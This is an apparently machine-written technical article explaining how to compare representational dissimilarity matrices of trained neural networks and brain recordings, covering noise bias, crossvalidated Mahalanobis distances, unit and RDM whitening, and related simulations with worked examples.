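# Noise-corrected, crossvalidated comparison of representational distance matrices between trained neural networks

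## Distance matrices of network activations and the four ways they vary

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit responds to the input with a number called its activation. Training adjusts the connections between units until the network performs some task. Two networks that perform the task equally well may still represent their inputs differently, and comparing their activations could show whether they do. This comparison is difficult because the numbering of units within a layer is arbitrary. Unit 7 of one network has no special relation to unit 7 of another, even if both have the same architecture and were trained on the same data. If one layer is wider than the other, the two lists of activations also differ in length. Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022) call the obvious measure, subtracting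 one network's activations from the other's entry by entry, "nearly always useless" in *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks*.

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they tested computer models against brain recordings. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) describes the difficulty of matching a model's units to a recording's channels, which may be single neurons or voxels, the small cubes of tissue in a brain scan. The method of the same name (RSA) avoids this matching. An analyst measures how far apart each pair of inputs lies within each system, then compares the two sets of distances.

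A stimulus is one input that every network in the comparison receives (neuroscientists often say "condition"). The activation pattern of a stimulus is the vector of all unit activations in one layer, or a point in a space with one axis per unit. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, call the geometry of these points the representational geometry. The distances between all pairs of points form the representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. For K stimuli, the RDM is a symmetric K × K matrix with zeros on the diagonal, so it has K(K − 1)/2 distinct distances. An instance is one trained network. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, use the word for networks that differ only in the random seed used to set their initial weights.

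### A three-stimulus matrix by hand

In a layer with two units, a photograph of a cat might produce the pattern (4, 5), a dog (1, 5) and a truck (1, 1). *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) defines the squared Euclidean distance between two patterns as the sum of the squared differences over units, divided by the number of units. This gives (3² + 0²)/2 = 4.5 for cat and dog, (3² + 4²)/2 = 12.5 for cat and truck, and (0² + 4²)/2 = 8 for dog and truck.

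| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Dog | 4.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Truck | 12.5 | 8 | 0 |

Swapping the two units changes the patterns to (5, 4), (5, 1) and (1, 1) but leaves the distances unchanged, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Rotation also preserves the distances, though less obviously. Replacing each original pattern (x, y) by (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y) rotates the plane by about 53 degrees and moves the cat to (−1.6, 6.2), the dog to (−3.4, 3.8) and the truck to (−0.2, 1.4). Every activation changes, and each new unit mixes both old ones. The squared differences between cat and dog are now 1.8² and 2.4², which still add up to 9, and the other two distances are also unchanged. In general, if δ is the difference between two patterns, written as a row, and Q is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, a reflection or a permutation), the new squared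 distance is δQQᵀδᵀ, which equals δδᵀ because QQᵀ is the identity.

The distances also don't depend on the layer's width, at least in simple cases. If a four-unit layer held two copies of each unit in a two-unit layer, every sum of squares would double and so would the divisor, leaving the distances unchanged. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a Neuromatch Academy tutorial by Bossio, Butkus and van den Bosch, runs 90 photographs through AlexNet, an image classifier whose first convolutional stage yields 46,656 activations per photograph. The matching brain data for one person's primary visual cortex have 2,950 voxels. Both reduce to a 90 × 90 RDM with 4,005 distinct distances, so an analyst can compare the two without pairing voxels with units.

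Stretching the activations does change the distances. Doubling the first unit's activations in the example changes the sums of squares for cat–dog, cat–truck and dog–truck from 9, 25 and 16 to 36, 52 and 16, so the dog is now closer to the truck than to the cat. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue against measures that ignore such stretching, even though the next layer could undo it by adjusting its weights. They prove that any index that ignores all invertible linear transformations gives the same score to every layer whose patterns are linearly independent, a condition that layers at least as wide as the number of stimuli can easily meet. With three photographs and three or more units, some linear map carries almost any three patterns onto almost any other three, so the index cannot tell them apart. They also observe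 that scale carries information that training reproduces, since networks trained from different initializations develop similar large principal components (the directions along which patterns vary most) and therefore similar Euclidean distances between examples.

Invariance to rotation also discards information. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, point out that sets of neurons with quite different tuning (the way a neuron's activity depends on the stimulus) can produce the same geometry. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, note that the analyst no longer knows which neuron does what, where the neurons sit, or whether the information about a feature is held by a few neurons or shared across the whole population. They regard this loss as an advantage or a disadvantage depending on the level of description one cares about.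 *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) argues that studying single-unit tuning requires complementary measures, which ignore the numbering of units but respond to rotations. The RDM is therefore enough to tell whether two networks place the same stimuli near each other, but not whether they have the same kinds of units.

The invariance also depends on the choice of distance. Mehrer and colleagues mainly use the correlation distance, which is one minus the Pearson correlation between two patterns. Shuffling the units never changes this distance, but some rotations do, because the correlation subtracts each pattern's mean over units and a rotation can change that mean. Neither shuffling nor rotation changes the Euclidean distance.

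### Comparing two matrices

To compare two networks' RDMs over the same stimuli, the analyst lists the distinct distances in each and measures how well the lists agree. Diedrichsen and colleagues match the measure to what a model predicts. If it predicts only the order of the distances, a rank correlation is appropriate because it uses only that order. If the spacing between distances is also meaningful, the Pearson correlation applies, which subtracts each list's average before comparing them. If zero is meaningful too, one can use the cosine similarity, which treats the lists as vectors and divides the sum of the products of matching entries by the lengths of both vectors. All three measures ignore overall scale. Mehrer and colleagues, for example, square the Pearson correlation between lists of 499,500 distances, from 1,000 test images, and call the result representational consistency.

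A correlation discards the zero point. Suppose that in one instance the cat and the dog produce identical patterns, and the distances for cat–dog, cat–truck and dog–truck are 0, 8 and 8. In another instance the distances are 4, 12 and 12. The Pearson correlation between the two lists is exactly 1, although only the second instance separates cats from dogs. The cosine is 0.97, which reflects the difference only slightly.

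Discarding the zero point can be useful because measurement noise moves it. When two identical patterns are each recorded with independent error, their estimated distance is above zero. If noise affects all stimuli equally, it adds the same constant to every squared distance, which changes the cosine between two RDMs but not their correlation. For example, suppose one RDM has distances 0, 8, 8 and another has 8, 8, 0, so that the dog is now at zero distance from the truck. Their cosine is 0.5 and their Pearson correlation is −0.5. If 20 is added to every distance in both, the cosine rises to 0.97 while the correlation stays at −0.5. In *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues therefore reserve the cosine for distances that are free of noise or that crossvalidation has corrected. Noise that differs between stimuli adds unequal amounts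 to the distances, so it affects the correlation too.

### Four sources of variation

Recomputing a trained network's RDM may give a different result, for reasons that depend on how the computation is repeated.

Activation noise is the variation in responses when the same stimuli are run through the same network instance more than once. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, write the response of a stochastic network to an input z as h(z) + ε(z), where h is a fixed map and ε is an error with mean zero, drawn independently on each pass. Dropout produces this noise by silencing units at random, and variational autoencoders produce it by sampling their internal codes. Researchers can also inject it deliberately. In AlexNet, dropout acts just before each of the first two fully connected layers, silencing each input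 with probability one half. Repeated passes of one photograph therefore give identical activations throughout the convolutional layers and begin to differ at the first fully connected layer. With dropout switched off and the weights fixed, the network is deterministic, so every pass produces the same RDM. Duong and colleagues describe a stochastic network as mapping each input to a probability distribution, rather than to a point as a deterministic network does.

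"Again" can also mean training the network anew from another seed. Turning off dropout does not remove seed variation, and averaging over passes does not reduce it, because each instance has its own map h. Mehrer and colleagues found that the RDMs of such instances diverge with depth even though the instances classify about equally well. Whether this variation counts as error depends on the estimand, the true quantity being estimated. Other seeds are irrelevant to a claim about one particular trained network. For a claim about an architecture and its training procedure, one instance is a sample of size one, and Mehrer and colleagues advise using groups of instances.

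A third possibility is to keep the instance and change the photographs. The distance between the old cat and the old dog stays the same, but the comparison now uses different distances, so the similarity score changes. Pospisil and colleagues analyze the resulting error for a related measure, shape distance, which rotates one network's patterns to match another's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. In the worst case, the standard estimator's error shrinks only with the square root of the number of stimuli, so halving it takes four times as many stimuli.

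Finally, the distances depend on which units are read. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) treats a table of activations as a small piece of a much larger table, with more rows (stimuli) and more columns (units) than anyone has measured. This is plainly true of electrodes in a brain. In an artificial network one can usually read every unit, so a sampling error arises only if the analyst keeps a subset or treats the layer as a sample from a hypothetical wider one. The three-photograph example shows how large this error can be. With the first unit alone, the dog and the truck coincide and the distances are 9, 9 and 0. With the second unit alone, the cat and the dog coincide and the distances are 0, 16 and 16. Averaging the two sets gives the original distances of 4.5, 12.5 and 8.

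The squared distance is an average over units, so the errors from sampling a random subset of units cancel on average, whereas activation noise biases the estimate upward. The sampling errors no longer cancel in a similarity score, because the score multiplies distances together. Chun and colleagues show that a widely used score can become arbitrarily small for two perfectly aligned representations if too few units are sampled.

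In brain research, Schütt and colleagues similarly split the variance of a result into parts due to the choice of subjects, the choice of conditions, and measurement noise combined with the interaction of subjects and conditions. If instances of a deterministic network replace the subjects, the measurement noise disappears but the interaction remains, because two instances trained from different seeds may represent cats similarly and trucks differently. The bootstrap estimates variability by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement. Simply resampling subjects and conditions together counts the combined noise and interaction part three times. To correct this, Schütt and colleagues add the variances from resampling subjects alone and conditions alone, double the sum, and subtract the variance from resampling both.

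A comparison of trained networks must establish which of the four sources of variation behaves like measurement noise and which correction fits each source. For neuroscience data, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte model each repeated measurement as the true patterns plus a fresh, independent error, with the true patterns and the channels held fixed. Activation noise is the natural candidate for such an error. Seed variation is a more doubtful one, because a new seed changes the units as well as the patterns. The crossnobis distance multiplies pattern differences from independent measurements, so the noise in one measurement is never multiplied by itself. The whitened unbiased RDM cosine similarity (WUC), a relative of the linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA) common in machine learning, also accounts for correlated errors among the distances. Both corrections need repeated measurements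 with independent errors. Two passes through a deterministic network give identical pattern differences, so their crossvalidated product is the ordinary squared distance.

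## The crossvalidated Mahalanobis distance in brain recordings

A person who sees the same photograph twice in a brain scanner produces two slightly different activation patterns. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates activity from the oxygen content of the blood in each voxel, and the signal also varies with head movement, scanner noise and unrelated brain activity. Researchers therefore show each stimulus in several scanning runs and average the results. Averaging brings each pattern closer to its true value, but the remaining noise biases the distances between patterns upward, and crossvalidation removes this bias.

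### Why noise inflates distances

Let δ be the true difference between the patterns of two stimuli, written as a row with one entry for each of P units. The true squared distance is d = δδᵀ/P. In repeat m (one run, for example) the researcher measures δ + ξₘ, where the noise ξₘ has mean zero and is independent of the noise in other repeats. Averaging M repeats gives δ + ξ̄, and the squared distance becomes

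(δ + ξ̄)(δ + ξ̄)ᵀ/P = δδᵀ/P + 2δξ̄ᵀ/P + ξ̄ξ̄ᵀ/P.

The middle term is positive in some experiments and negative in others, and its expected value is zero. The last term is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. Its expected value is v/M, where v is the variance of the pattern difference in a single repeat, averaged over units. Diedrichsen and colleagues therefore give the expected value of the ordinary estimate as d + v/M.

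Suppose the noise has variance 1 in every unit and is independent between stimuli. A difference between two noisy patterns then has variance v = 2, and with two repeats the bias is 2/2 = 1. If one pair of stimuli has a true distance of 0.2 and another has 1.0, the expected estimates are 1.2 and 2.0. The second pair is five times as far apart as the first but appears only 1.67 times as far apart. More repeats reduce the bias, but even with 20, the expected estimates are 0.3 and 1.1, a ratio of 3.67.

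A Pearson or rank correlation between RDMs is unaffected by this bias only if the bias is the same for every pair. If the noise in the responses to two stimuli has correlation r within a repeat, part of it cancels in the subtraction and v falls to 2(1 − r). For example, a third pair with a true distance of 1.3 and r = 0.5 has a bias of only 0.5, so its expected estimate is 1.8. This is below the expected estimate of 2.0 for the pair whose true distance is 1.0. The noise has reversed the order of the two distances, and this error would affect a rank correlation.

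Such correlations are common in fMRI because the blood response to a stimulus can last up to 30 seconds and overlaps with the response to the next one. Unequal amounts of data have a similar effect. If a researcher discards the trials on which a participant made mistakes, the stimuli with fewer remaining trials have noisier patterns and appear further from the other stimuli.

### Multiplying one repeat by another

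The ordinary estimate is an average of M² products, one for each way of choosing a first and a second repeat. In M of these products a repeat meets itself, and only these cause the bias. The crossvalidated estimate leaves them out:

d̃ = [1/(M(M − 1))] Σₘ≠ₙ (δ + ξₘ)(δ + ξₙ)ᵀ/P.

Each remaining product expands to δδᵀ + δξₙᵀ + ξₘδᵀ + ξₘξₙᵀ. The second and third terms have expected value zero because the noise has mean zero, and the last because the noise in the two repeats is independent, so only the true distance is left in expectation. The noise does not have to be normally distributed or equally strong for all stimuli. One can also compute the variance of the pattern difference between repeats, divide it by M and subtract it from the ordinary distance, which gives algebraically the same estimate.

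With more than two repeats, there are several ways to organize the calculation. Walther (2014), in *Estimating representational dissimilarity measures*, illustrates them with four runs. One can multiply each run by the average of the other three, or multiply the average of two runs by the average of the other two. Both schemes give the same number when averaged over all the ways of dividing the runs, because they weight the six pairs of runs equally.

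A crossvalidated distance can be negative. Suppose two stimuli have identical true patterns in a layer of two units, and noise alone produces a measured difference of (1, 0) in the first repeat and (−1, 1) in the second. The crossvalidated estimate is (1 × −1 + 0 × 1)/2 = −0.5. The ordinary estimate uses the average difference, (0, 0.5), and gives 0.125. When the true distance is zero, an unbiased estimate has to fall below zero in some experiments to balance those in which it falls above. Replacing the negative values with zeros would bring back the upward bias. Schütt and colleagues use the word "dissimilarity" partly because a quantity that can be negative is not a distance in the mathematical sense.

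The crossvalidated Euclidean distance uses two repeats of the same stimuli, and exchanging them leaves the result unchanged. It involves no fitting or prediction, unlike crossvalidation in machine learning, which usually means fitting a model to part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest. Walther nevertheless labels one run "training" and the other "testing", which makes more sense once the analyst also accounts for the noise covariance, as described below.

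### The price in variance

Dropping products means averaging fewer of them, so the crossvalidated estimate varies more from one experiment to the next. If the noise is normally distributed and independent across units with equal variance, the two variances are

ordinary: 4dv/(MP) + 2v²/(M²P)

crossvalidated: 4dv/(MP) + 2v²/(M(M − 1)P).

The first term comes from multiplying the true difference by noise and is the same for both. The second comes from multiplying noise by noise, and crossvalidation increases it by a factor of M/(M − 1), so it doubles with two repeats and grows by 11% with ten. The table continues the example above, with two repeats and a layer of 50 units.

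| True distance | Ordinary: expected value | Ordinary: standard deviation | Crossvalidated: expected value | Crossvalidated: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

The crossvalidated version is clearly the better estimate of the distance itself here, because the bias of 1 that crossvalidation removes is much larger than the spread it adds. If the analyst only wants to correlate two RDMs, however, the extra spread is harmful, while the bias is harmless because it is constant.

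Researchers can reduce the penalty M/(M − 1) without collecting more data by dividing the same recording into more repeats. Each repeat is then noisier, but the penalty still approaches 1 as the number of repeats, M, grows. The repeats must remain independent, and fMRI noise is correlated over time, which limits how finely one can divide a session. Researchers therefore usually treat whole runs as the repeats.

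An unbiased zero point also lets researchers test whether a region distinguishes two stimuli at all. With ordinary distances, it would always appear to. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, derived the variance of the crossvalidated estimate and used it to build a significance test. In 10,000 simulated experiments with no true differences, the test gave a false positive 4.97% of the time at a nominal rate of 5%. They then applied it to recordings of finger movements from the left motor cortex of one person. All ten pairs of fingers on the right hand, which this part of the brain controls, had distances significantly above zero, as did six of the ten pairs on the left hand.

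Crossvalidation removes the bias from distance estimates but not the rest of the noise, so two people with the same true geometry can still have dissimilar RDMs if one of them gives noisy data. *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps*, an fMRI study, found that patients' finger RDMs were less typical than expected, even for the uninjured hand. The RDMs used crossvalidated distances, but the researchers still had to compare them across runs to rule out unreliable measurement as the explanation.

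### Two models and data without a signal

Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated how the bias affects model comparison, using four stimuli and 50 channels. One model grouped stimulus 1 with 2 and stimulus 3 with 4, while the other grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The data were pure noise, with a correlation of 0.15 between neighboring stimuli (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4). Since neither model was true, a fair procedure would pick each half the time. Ordinary distances, compared with the models by Pearson correlation, favored the first model in 76.8% of simulations. Crossvalidated distances, compared by cosine similarity, favored each model in 50% of simulations.

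The difference follows from the formula for v. With a noise variance of 1, v is 1.7 for neighbors and 2 for all other pairs. Noise alone therefore makes stimuli 1 and 2 look closer together, and also 3 and 4, as the first model predicts. Stimuli 2 and 3 also look closer, but this favors neither model because both place them in different groups.

When Diedrichsen and colleagues generated data from one of the two models and kept the correlated noise, ordinary distances led to the correct model 65.1% of the time on average. This accuracy did not depend on the number of repeats, because the total amount of data stayed the same. Crossvalidated distances were less accurate with two repeats and more accurate with more than two. With independent noise, ordinary distances and Pearson correlation were more accurate for any number of repeats, although their lead shrank as the number grew.

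Ordinary distances were not always better under independent noise. In another simulation, the two models had the same categories and differed only in the ratio of within-category to between-category distances. The Pearson correlation is unaffected by the zero point, so it performed at chance. Only the cosine with crossvalidated distances could distinguish the models.

These simulations always used the Pearson correlation to compare ordinary distances and the cosine to compare crossvalidated ones, so the differences in accuracy reflect both the estimator and the comparison measure. The 76.8% is easier to interpret, because neither measure would remove a bias that differs between pairs. Diedrichsen and colleagues conclude that protection against such biases is usually worth the extra variance, especially with many repeats. The case for crossvalidation is weaker when the noise is known to be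 independent and equal across stimuli, and it then depends on whether the zero point matters.

### Weighting units by their noise

The distances so far give every unit equal weight, but some voxels are much noisier than others, and neighboring voxels tend to share their noise. Unit whitening corrects for both by multiplying each pattern by C^(−1/2), where C is the covariance matrix of the noise across units. This makes the noise equally strong in all directions. The squared Euclidean distance between whitened patterns is the squared Mahalanobis distance, δC⁻¹δᵀ/P. Its crossvalidated version is called the crossnobis distance.

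Consider two units whose noise has variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The pattern differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean length. The noise mostly moves both units up or down together, so it often resembles the first difference and rarely the second. The squared Mahalanobis distances, divided by the number of units, are 0.56 and 5. If the noise is normal and the two stimuli are equally frequent, the best linear classifier would identify the stimulus from a single measurement about 70% of the time in the first case and 94% in the second.

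The crossnobis distance is closely related to such a classifier. The analyst uses one repeat to compute the weights, δ̂₁C⁻¹, which define the direction that best separates the two stimuli, and then measures how far apart the stimuli lie along this direction in the other repeat. Neuroscientists also call the crossnobis distance the linear discriminant contrast. Unlike classification accuracy, the distance does not level off at 100% when two patterns are very far apart.

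Whitening also makes the whole RDM easier to interpret. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2016) point out in *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* that if the noise is equally strong in all directions, two representations with the same Euclidean RDM carry the same information about the stimuli, and any decoder that begins with a linear transformation can extract it equally well from either. Without whitening, two regions could have the same RDM even though noise hides the important differences in only one of them.

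C has to be estimated from the data. In fMRI, the analyst fits a model that predicts each voxel's signal over time from the sequence of stimuli, then estimates C from the residuals, the part of the signal that the model does not explain. A good estimate requires many observations. An experiment with eight runs of 123 images yields at most 984 independent residuals, which can vary in at most 984 directions. For a region of 2,950 voxels, like the visual cortex data in the previous section, the estimated noise would be zero in at least 1,966 directions, so the matrix would have no inverse. Even with enough observations for an inverse, directions that happen to show little noise in the sample would receive far too much weight.

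The usual remedy is shrinkage, which replaces the estimate C with

C_h = h · diag(C) + (1 − h) · C,

where diag(C) keeps the variances and sets all covariances to zero. At h = 0 nothing changes, and at h = 1 each unit is simply divided by its own noise level. The mixture is invertible for any h above zero, provided that every unit has some noise. In the finger-movement data, Diedrichsen and colleagues found that RDMs from odd and even runs agreed best at a value near 0.4. The 2020 paper on whitened comparison recommends 0.2 to 0.4 for fMRI. These values come from experience with voxels, and nothing in the derivation suggests that they should suit other kinds of measurement.

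Shrinkage changes the quantity being estimated, so it is no longer the true Mahalanobis distance. In the two-unit example, h = 0.4 reduces the correlation from 0.8 to 0.48, which changes the squared distances from 0.56 and 5 to 0.68 and 1.92. Crossvalidation estimates these new values without bias, assuming that errors in the covariance estimate are independent of errors in the patterns. A true distance of zero stays at zero for any h.

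Some correlation between units also remains after whitening. This makes the distances more variable, because averaging over correlated units removes less noise. In one simulation by Diedrichsen and colleagues, 216 voxels with strongly correlated noise were equivalent to only about 15 independent voxels.

Recordings of single neurons need a different treatment because spike counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A neuron's spike count has a standard deviation of 10 when its mean is 100, but only 2 when its mean is 4, so a single covariance matrix cannot describe the noise in both strong and weak responses. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend taking the square root of the firing rates first, which brings both standard deviations close to 0.5. The crossvalidated distance remains unbiased for any noise distribution, but it now estimates the distance between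 average square-rooted responses.

Another option is to build the Poisson distribution into the distance. The symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Poisson distributions with rates a and b is proportional to (a − b)(log a − log b), summed over neurons. The crossvalidated version takes the difference in rates from one repeat and the difference in logarithms from another. If the true rates are equal, the first factor has expected value zero, so the expected distance is again zero. If they are unequal, a small bias can remain because the average logarithm of a noisy rate differs from the logarithm of its average.

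### Does whitening make distances more reliable?

The main evidence for unit whitening comes from *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (Walther, Nili and colleagues, 2016), which compared several distance measures in simulations and four fMRI datasets. It measured reliability by how well RDMs from separate parts of the data agreed. Whitening improved reliability for every measure, including the correlation distance and classification accuracy. Continuous distances were more reliable than classification accuracy, partly because a classifier reduces each measurement to a right or wrong answer. *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations* also found whitening critical for detecting whether a region distinguishes individual stimuli.

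In *The unreliable influence of multivariate noise normalization*, Ritchie, Lee Masson and colleagues (2021) repeated the test on three other fMRI datasets and got mixed results. They computed RDMs with four measures (correlation distance, classifier accuracy, and crossvalidated Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances), with and without whitening. They measured reliability within a person by correlating the RDMs from odd and even runs, and reliability between people by correlating each person's RDM with the average of the other people's RDMs.

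| Stimuli and brain region | People | Runs | Effect of whitening within a person | Effect of whitening between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 striped gratings, primary visual cortex | 10 | 12 | Higher for all four measures | Higher for all but classifier accuracy |
| 54 object images, object-selective visual cortex | 14 | 16 (14 for one person) | Higher only for the two crossvalidated distances | Higher for all but classifier accuracy |
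| 75 videos of touch, temporoparietal junction | 21 | 6 | Lower overall, but among single measures significant only for correlation distance | Lower for all four measures |

In this design, the crossnobis distance corresponds to whitening followed by the crossvalidated Euclidean distance. Ritchie and colleagues use the name "Mahalanobis distance" for a measure that already includes a covariance matrix, which they estimated from the responses to the two stimuli being compared. The crossnobis distance outperformed its unwhitened counterpart in two of the three datasets, partly because the unwhitened Euclidean distances were less reliable than the correlation distances to begin with.

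It is unclear why whitening failed in the third dataset. That dataset had the fewest runs, but when Ritchie and colleagues cut the first dataset to six runs, whitening still substantially improved both crossvalidated distances. An earlier conference paper, *The Unreliable Influence of Noise Normalization on the Reliability of Neural Dissimilarity* (Ritchie, Lee Masson and colleagues, 2019), suggested that whitening might help only in regions with a clear spatial layout, such as early visual cortex, which maps the visual field. The 2021 results count against this as a full explanation, because in early visual cortex whitening improved within-person reliability for only one of the four measures in the second dataset and for none in the third.

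The covariances seem to cause both the gains and the losses. When Ritchie and colleagues only divided each voxel by its own noise level, the third dataset showed no significant change. In the first dataset, this simpler correction helped all four measures, though it helped the two crossvalidated distances less than full whitening did. Ritchie and colleagues also estimated the covariance separately for each run, whereas Diedrichsen and colleagues pool the residuals from all runs. Separate estimates mean that each run's patterns are transformed slightly differently before they are multiplied together, but it is unknown whether this affected the results.

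High reliability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a bias that recurs in both halves of the data raises reliability. In the pure-noise simulation above, ordinary distances would tend to be smaller for neighboring stimuli in both the odd and even repeats, although the data contain no signal. A loss of reliability could therefore mean that an analysis has removed a stable artifact. That explanation is less convincing for the third dataset, where whitening also lowered the correlation between the brain RDMs and a simple model that separated social from nonsocial touch. The evidence supports whitening as a reasonable default for visual and motor regions, but its benefit needs checking in each new kind of data.

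### What the repeats must have in common

Crossvalidation works outside the brain wherever its assumptions hold, whether or not whitening improves reliability there. In the measurement model of Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, the noise includes the brain's own variation from trial to trial as well as scanner errors, so it doesn't have to come from a measuring instrument, but it must be independent between repeats. If a share ρ of the noise variance is common to all repeats, the crossvalidated distance has a bias of ρv. In the running example, where v = 2, a share of 10% adds 0.2, which doubles the smaller of the two true distances. More repeats don't reduce this bias, because every product contains the same shared noise.

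Crossvalidation also requires the same units in the same order in every repeat. The cat and the dog in the previous section differed by (3, 0), a squared distance of 4.5. If the two units changed places before the second repeat, the measured difference there would be (0, 3), and the crossvalidated distance would be zero even without noise. An ordinary RDM computed separately from each repeat would be unaffected. For the same reason, fMRI researchers crossvalidate between runs of one person and not between people, because voxels do not correspond across people. With whitening, both repeats must also go through the same transformation.

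Finally, the noise must have mean zero, or the same mean for both stimuli so that the mean cancels in the subtraction. An error that shifts the pattern of one stimulus in the same way every time can't be distinguished from a real response, however many repeats are recorded. In a network with dropout, for instance, crossvalidation would recover the distances between average noisy responses, and these averages may differ from the responses with dropout switched off.

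## Whitened comparison of distance matrices, tested on finger movements and object images

Crossvalidation removes the bias from each distance in an RDM, but the remaining errors are correlated. If noise shifts the measured pattern for a photograph of a cat, all of that photograph's distances change at once. A plain cosine or Pearson correlation treats these changes as independent evidence about the geometry, although they have a single cause. RDM whitening corrects for this by weighting the distances according to the covariance of their errors. Diedrichsen and colleagues developed it for brain data, but linear CKA, a popular similarity score in machine learning, already contains the same weighting.

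### Distances that share a stimulus

Suppose that all true distances are zero and that the noise ξᵢ on each stimulus i is independent, with variance 1. The measured difference between stimuli 1 and 2 is then ξ₁ − ξ₂, and the difference between 1 and 3 is ξ₁ − ξ₃. Each has variance 2. Because both contain ξ₁, their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Squared distances are products of such differences, so if the noise is normally distributed, the correlation between the two squared distances is 0.5² = 0.25. The distances 1–2 and 3–4 have no stimulus in common, so their errors are uncorrelated.

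Four stimuli have six distances. The table shows V, the covariance matrix of their errors, scaled so that each variance is 1.

| | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1–3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1–4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2–3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2–4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
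| 3–4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The general method is to square every entry of the covariance matrix of the pattern differences. This also works when the noise variance differs between stimuli. For example, if stimulus 1 has twice the noise variance of the others, the correlation between distances 1–2 and 1–3 rises to 0.44, while the correlation between distances 1–2 and 2–3 falls to 0.17. Noise correlations between units only multiply V by a constant, which cancels in the score below.

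Let d̃ be the list of crossvalidated distances and m the distances that a model predicts. The whitened unbiased RDM cosine similarity is

WUC = d̃ᵀV⁻¹m / √(d̃ᵀV⁻¹d̃ × mᵀV⁻¹m).

Without V⁻¹, this would be the ordinary cosine. Including V⁻¹ is equivalent to multiplying both lists by V^(−1/2), which makes the errors in d̃ independent and equally large, and then taking the cosine. Unit whitening does something similar to a layer's units before the distances are computed, and an analyst can use either correction without the other. For ordinary distances, there is also a whitened Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's mean before applying V⁻¹.

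This V leaves out the part of the error that comes from multiplying the true difference by noise. That part grows with the true distance. Diedrichsen and colleagues earlier proposed estimating it from the data, but the calculation was slow because each step required inverting a matrix with one row per distance. In fMRI, it is also hard to separate the spatial structure of the signal from that of the noise. Assuming that all true distances are zero avoids both problems.

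### How unequal the errors are

The eigenvectors of V are patterns of error across the RDM that vary independently, and the eigenvalues give their relative variances. When the noise is independent and equal, they depend only on the number of stimuli, K.

| Pattern of error | Number of directions | Relative variance | With 1,000 stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distances rise or fall together | 1 | K | 1 direction with variance 1,000 |
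| Some stimuli move away from all the rest, others move closer | K − 1 | K/2 | 999 directions with variance 500 |
| Distances change but each stimulus keeps its average distance | K(K − 3)/2 | 1 | 498,500 directions with variance 1 |

Diedrichsen and colleagues print the last count as K(K − 3), but it must be K(K − 3)/2 for the counts to add up to the number of distances, K(K − 1)/2.

A plain cosine weights a mismatch in the overall level of the distances the same as an equally large mismatch in their finer structure, even though the finer structure is much less noisy. With 40 stimuli, the overall level has 40 times the variance of most other directions. Whitening matters only if the models disagree along directions with unequal variance. The two models in the previous section that grouped four stimuli into different pairs predict the same average distance for every stimulus. They differ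 only along directions in the last row of the table, so whitening doesn't change the choice between them.

Network studies can use many more stimuli than brain studies. With 1,000 images there are 499,500 distances, and each shares an image with only 0.4% of the others. V therefore consists almost entirely of zeros, but it still matters because, based on its eigenvalues, the 1,000 noisiest directions (0.2% of the total) contain half of the error variance. The Pearson correlation removes the noisiest one by subtracting the mean, but it leaves the other 999 at full weight. These figures hold for a network only if its errors behave like independent noise in the patterns.

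### Simulations with a known answer

Diedrichsen and colleagues tested whitening on simulated data based on three published fMRI experiments. In each simulation, they generated data from one model and checked whether a measure ranked that model above a competitor. Two of the experiments studied finger movements in the primary motor cortex, one with 5 single fingers and the other with 31 finger combinations. One model's distances came from how people naturally move their hands, and the other's came from muscle activity. The two models were hard to tell apart because their RDMs were similar, with a correlation of 0.85 in the five-finger experiment. The third experiment measured responses to images of animate and inanimate objects in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. The competing models were the layers of a neural network. The paper gives the design as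 92 images and 8 layers in one place, and as 96 images and 7 layers in another.

Every simulated dataset had 8 runs and 160 voxels, with independent, normally distributed noise. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets for each model and setting, across a range of signal strengths. They used a likelihood-ratio test, which chooses the model that makes the data most probable, as an upper bound on performance. No other procedure can do better when the assumed distributions are correct, as they were here.

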